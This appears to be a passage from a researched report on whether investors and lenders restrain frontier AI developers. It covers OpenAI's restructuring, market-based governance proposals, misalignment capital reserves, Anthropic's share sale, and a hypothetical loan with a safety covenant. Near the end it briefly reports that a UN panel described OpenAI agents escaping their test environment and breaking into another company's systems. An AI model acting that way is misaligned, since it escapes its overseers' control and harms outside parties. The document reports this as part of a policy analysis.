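| March 2025 | Up to $40 billion from SoftBank and co-investors, at $260 billion before the new money | $20 billion of it depends on a restructuring by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in some circumstances |
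| February 2026 | $30 billion from SoftBank | Customary closing conditions only |

Sources differ on what would have happened if OpenAI had missed the 2024 deadline. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back. The Peak, citing documents seen by the New York Times, said the investment would turn into debt. Either way, OpenAI might have had to repay the money. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) said the total for the next round would have fallen by half without the restructuring.

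Investors wanted ordinary shares in OpenAI, which wrote in December 2024 that at this scale they needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". OpenAI's first restructuring plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

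OpenAI's restructuring went ahead in October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

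Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called this control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on December 26, according to its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). It either accepted the risk that the committee would halt a profitable model or expected that the committee never would. SoftBank's next $30 billion investment had no restructuring condition, as its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) shows.

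An investor that can make $20 billion conditional on a company's legal form could also make it conditional on an outside safety review. But the investor would have to want the review more than the shares, and OpenAI had plenty of willing investors. ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain* reports that OpenAI even asked investors in the 2024 round not to fund its rivals. Apple had reportedly been in talks to invest but did not take part, and the round still set a record for venture capital.

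### Proposals to govern AI through finance

Some researchers think financiers would demand more safety if they could see the risks. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) proposes four tools: insurance, audits, purchasing standards and due diligence (the checks investors make before investing). All four depend on standard disclosures that let outsiders compare developers' risks. Property insurance offers a model. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in disaster-prone areas, owners replaced roofs and made other improvements to get better rates.

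Tomei and colleagues describe an investor's decision with a standard formula:

risk-adjusted value = expected profit − λ × standard deviation of profit

The standard deviation measures how uncertain the profit is, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes uncertainty. If an investment has an expected profit of $30 and a standard deviation of $40, an investor with a λ of 0.5 values it at $10. If a safety failure raises the standard deviation to $60, the value drops to zero and the investor has no reason to buy.

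Poor information can change the result. The model multiplies λ by e^(s × I), where I is how much less the investor knows than the developer. Ignorance makes an investor too cautious if s is positive and too bold if it is negative. With s at −0.5 and I at 2, the same investor acts as if λ were about 0.18, and still values the investment at $19 after the safety failure. Better disclosure would bring λ back toward 0.5.

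The formula counts only the investor's own profit. Harm to other people reduces that profit if the developer has to pay for it, but even then shareholders cannot lose more than they invested. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that expected profit leaves out the cost of such harm unless somebody adds it, and they do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

Their example of investor pressure is BP, which lost 55% of its market value after its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. They credit investors with forcing the company to disclose more about its risks and pushing it toward renewable energy. But this pressure came after the spill, and some of it later reversed. In February 2025, BP cut its planned spending on low-carbon energy by more than $5 billion a year, while investors were pressing for higher returns.

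Rosenbacke and colleagues want large funds to put three questions to every developer they own shares in. Who inside the company can stop a system? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? A proper answer must include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and either a way to stop the system that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has done so. Funds would publish which companies had answered and vote their shares accordingly.

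The questions take little effort to ask, and a trustee who ignored a publicly named risk might later have to explain why. Rosenbacke and colleagues would eventually go further and have funds and insurers require outside supervision before they invest or provide cover. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind.

A more demanding idea is to make developers hold capital against misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Banks must similarly hold more capital against riskier loans. In one illustrative version, a developer would reserve 1% to 3% of its revenue from a narrow model whose outputs it could formally verify, and 20% to 35% from a highly capable model whose reasoning nobody could verify. Safer models would tie up less money, so the developer would have a financial reason to make them.

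At Anthropic's annual revenue rate in the third quarter, the higher requirement would be between $14 billion and $24 billion. Anthropic had more than five times that much on hand in October, so it could have met the requirement without slowing down, though a poorer competitor might not have been able to.

AI developers also differ from banks in the losses they can cause. A bank's capital protects its depositors from bad loans, but no reserve could make up for a catastrophe that killed many people. Supporters reply that regulators can act on the financial cost now, and that even an inadequate reserve would discourage recklessness. A reserve requirement would need a measure of misalignment that developers could not easily game. A government would also have to impose the requirement, since no developer would choose to tie up so much money while its competitors did not.

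### Why investors may not restrain developers

Investors have backed developers that loosened their safety commitments. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy to remove a commitment to pause, the same month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, points out that SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, had lowered Anthropic's score twice, from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later. The lower grades didn't prevent the investment, though the timing doesn't show that investors asked for the policy change.

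Even an investor who fears that AI will kill everyone may have little financial reason to refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. An investor who put it at 10% might offer 10% less for Anthropic's shares, or about $75 instead of the $83 they sold for in November. Even that discount may be too large, because the investor's other holdings would also be worthless if everyone died.

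In a disaster that people survived, a pension fund that owns shares across the economy would lose money on many companies at once, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that it could not hedge that loss. The fund would benefit if every developer were more careful, but it would gain little by selling its stake in one of them, because another investor would buy the shares.

That is also the main practical objection to refusing new money. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that binding limits take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, so that no developer has to go first. Investors could make a similar agreement to insist on those limits, though it would carry the antitrust risks of any joint refusal.

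Investors also know less than the developer about what its models can do. Outside evaluators could narrow the gap by publishing findings that investors can read. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each committed to giving such evaluators permanent access like an employee's. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that these evaluators would have no power to stop anything.

Shareholders often lack the votes to act on what they learn. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. OpenAI's investors can't appoint directors, and Musk controls SpaceX. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 research proposal, raises the possibility that developers have escaped their investors' influence. If they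 have, it would matter little whether those investors cared about safety.

Founders' control can also protect a careful developer from shareholders who want it to move faster. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' profits against a public purpose, in its case the responsible development of AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. But the founders' freedom only makes a difference if they want to use it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will not slow down alone and expects to lose to competitors unless it uses AI to improve its own AI.

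### What investors did in 2025 and 2026

Before its share sale, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing for its own public offering. Investors still bought the shares, and the price rose 17% on the first day of trading.

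Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves, because investors who were warned have a weaker case if they sue later. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus written for the public. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing. A more candid filing might have deterred a few more buyers, but the warning was already clear enough for anyone inclined to refuse on safety grounds.

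The sale also followed alarming news in September 2026. The leaders of the largest developers said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, and a panel set up by the United Nations described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. Between late October and late November, financiers supplied $188 billion through Anthropic's second chip financing, its share sale and SpaceX's chip lease. They asked for higher interest and stronger guarantees, but no report says anyone asked for a safety measure.

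Shareholders who file resolutions on AI have mostly asked for reports. In February 2024 a union proposal that Apple disclose more about its use of AI won about 37% of the vote, and a similar one at Netflix won 43% that June. Neither company is a frontier developer. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders have enough votes to defeat almost any such proposal. Anthropic's public shareholders have owned their shares for less than a month. No resolution from 2025 or 2026 is known to have delayed a frontier model.

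Norway's sovereign wealth fund told companies in 2023 that it expected their boards to understand and oversee the risks of AI, and it has remained a major shareholder in the technology companies that build AI. Tomei and colleagues note that 1,395 investors managing $59 trillion have endorsed the UN Principles for Responsible Investment. The principles commit these investors to consider more than financial accounts, but do not require them to refuse any investment.

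CoreWeave's and SpaceX's published covenants do not mention AI safety, but loan contracts commonly require borrowers to obey the law, and many let lenders withhold further funds after an event that seriously damages the borrower's business. A dangerous model could trigger such terms if it put the borrower in breach of the law or led to a ruinous lawsuit, but not if it was legal and profitable.

Lenders have attached other social conditions to loans. Since 2003 many banks have followed the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for financing large projects such as dams and mines. The borrower promises to carry out an environmental and social plan, and independent consultants check the riskier projects. If the promise is broken, the bank first works with the borrower on a remedy but can eventually declare a default.

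### A loan with a safety covenant

A lender to an AI developer could copy this arrangement. Suppose a group of lenders commits $20 billion for chips. The developer draws $2 billion a month for ten months, paying interest during that period, and then repays the loan in five equal yearly installments at 8% interest. It promises not to use or release any model above an agreed level of capability until an independent evaluator confirms the model has passed written safety tests. It also promises to report within three days if a model breaks into an outside computer system.

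The developer breaches the covenant if it uses an untested model or hides a break-in. The evaluator decides whether either has happened, because banks lack the expertise. The evaluator needs employee-like access and is paid from an account that the developer funds at the start and can't freeze. A clear finding protects the lenders, who could owe damages if they withheld money without good cause.

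After a breach, the lenders can immediately suspend the next draw. The developer has 60 days to fix it. If it doesn't, the lenders can raise the interest rate by two percentage points, which would cost the developer up to $400 million a year, or demand full repayment and take the chips if the developer can't pay.

How much pressure this puts on the developer depends on when the breach occurs.

| Time of breach | Money lenders can still withhold | Debt they could call in |
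|---|---|---|
| Before the first draw | $20 billion | $0 |
| After five draws | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| After the last draw | $0 | $20 billion |
| After three yearly payments | $0 | $8.9 billion |
| After five yearly payments | $0 | $0 |

The lenders can stop the purchase before the first draw without risking any of their own money. Once they have lent the full amount, they can only threaten to call in the debt, and doing so could cost them billions.

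Suppose the breach comes right after the last draw, when a hurried sale of the chips would raise $12 billion and the developer has nothing else to pay with. Calling in the loan would cost the lenders $8 billion. If they waive the breach, they might charge a 0.5% fee, or $100 million, and keep collecting payments. If they see a 5% chance that the developer will default later and cost them $10 billion, their expected loss is $500 million, or $400 million after the fee. On these figures, enforcement would make financial sense only if they put the chance of a later default at about 80% or more.

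The calculation changes if the developer can borrow elsewhere. It could then repay the $20 billion as soon as the lenders asked for it, and they would lose only future interest. But repayment would also free the developer from the covenant, so it could go on using the model. Enforcing the promise is therefore more likely to stop the model when the developer cannot borrow elsewhere, which is also when the lenders could lose a great deal of money.

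A lender that cared more about the danger than about the money might still be outvoted. In most large loans, lenders holding more than half of the debt can waive a breach of this kind for the whole group. A bank with a tenth of the loan could not block the waiver or call in the loan on its own.

A developer could also pay to avoid the covenant from the start. If another group offered the same $20 billion without it at 10% interest, the yearly payments would rise from $5.0 billion to $5.3 billion. A developer that expected the safety tests to delay an important model by even a few weeks might well take the second offer.

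The lenders could avoid some of these problems by requiring the developer to give the evaluator direct power to halt a model, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for outside supervisors. The evaluator would not have to weigh the danger against a loss on the chips. The contract could let the evaluator keep that power after the developer repaid the loan, but the developer might then withdraw or move the work elsewhere, and the lenders would have no money left to withhold.
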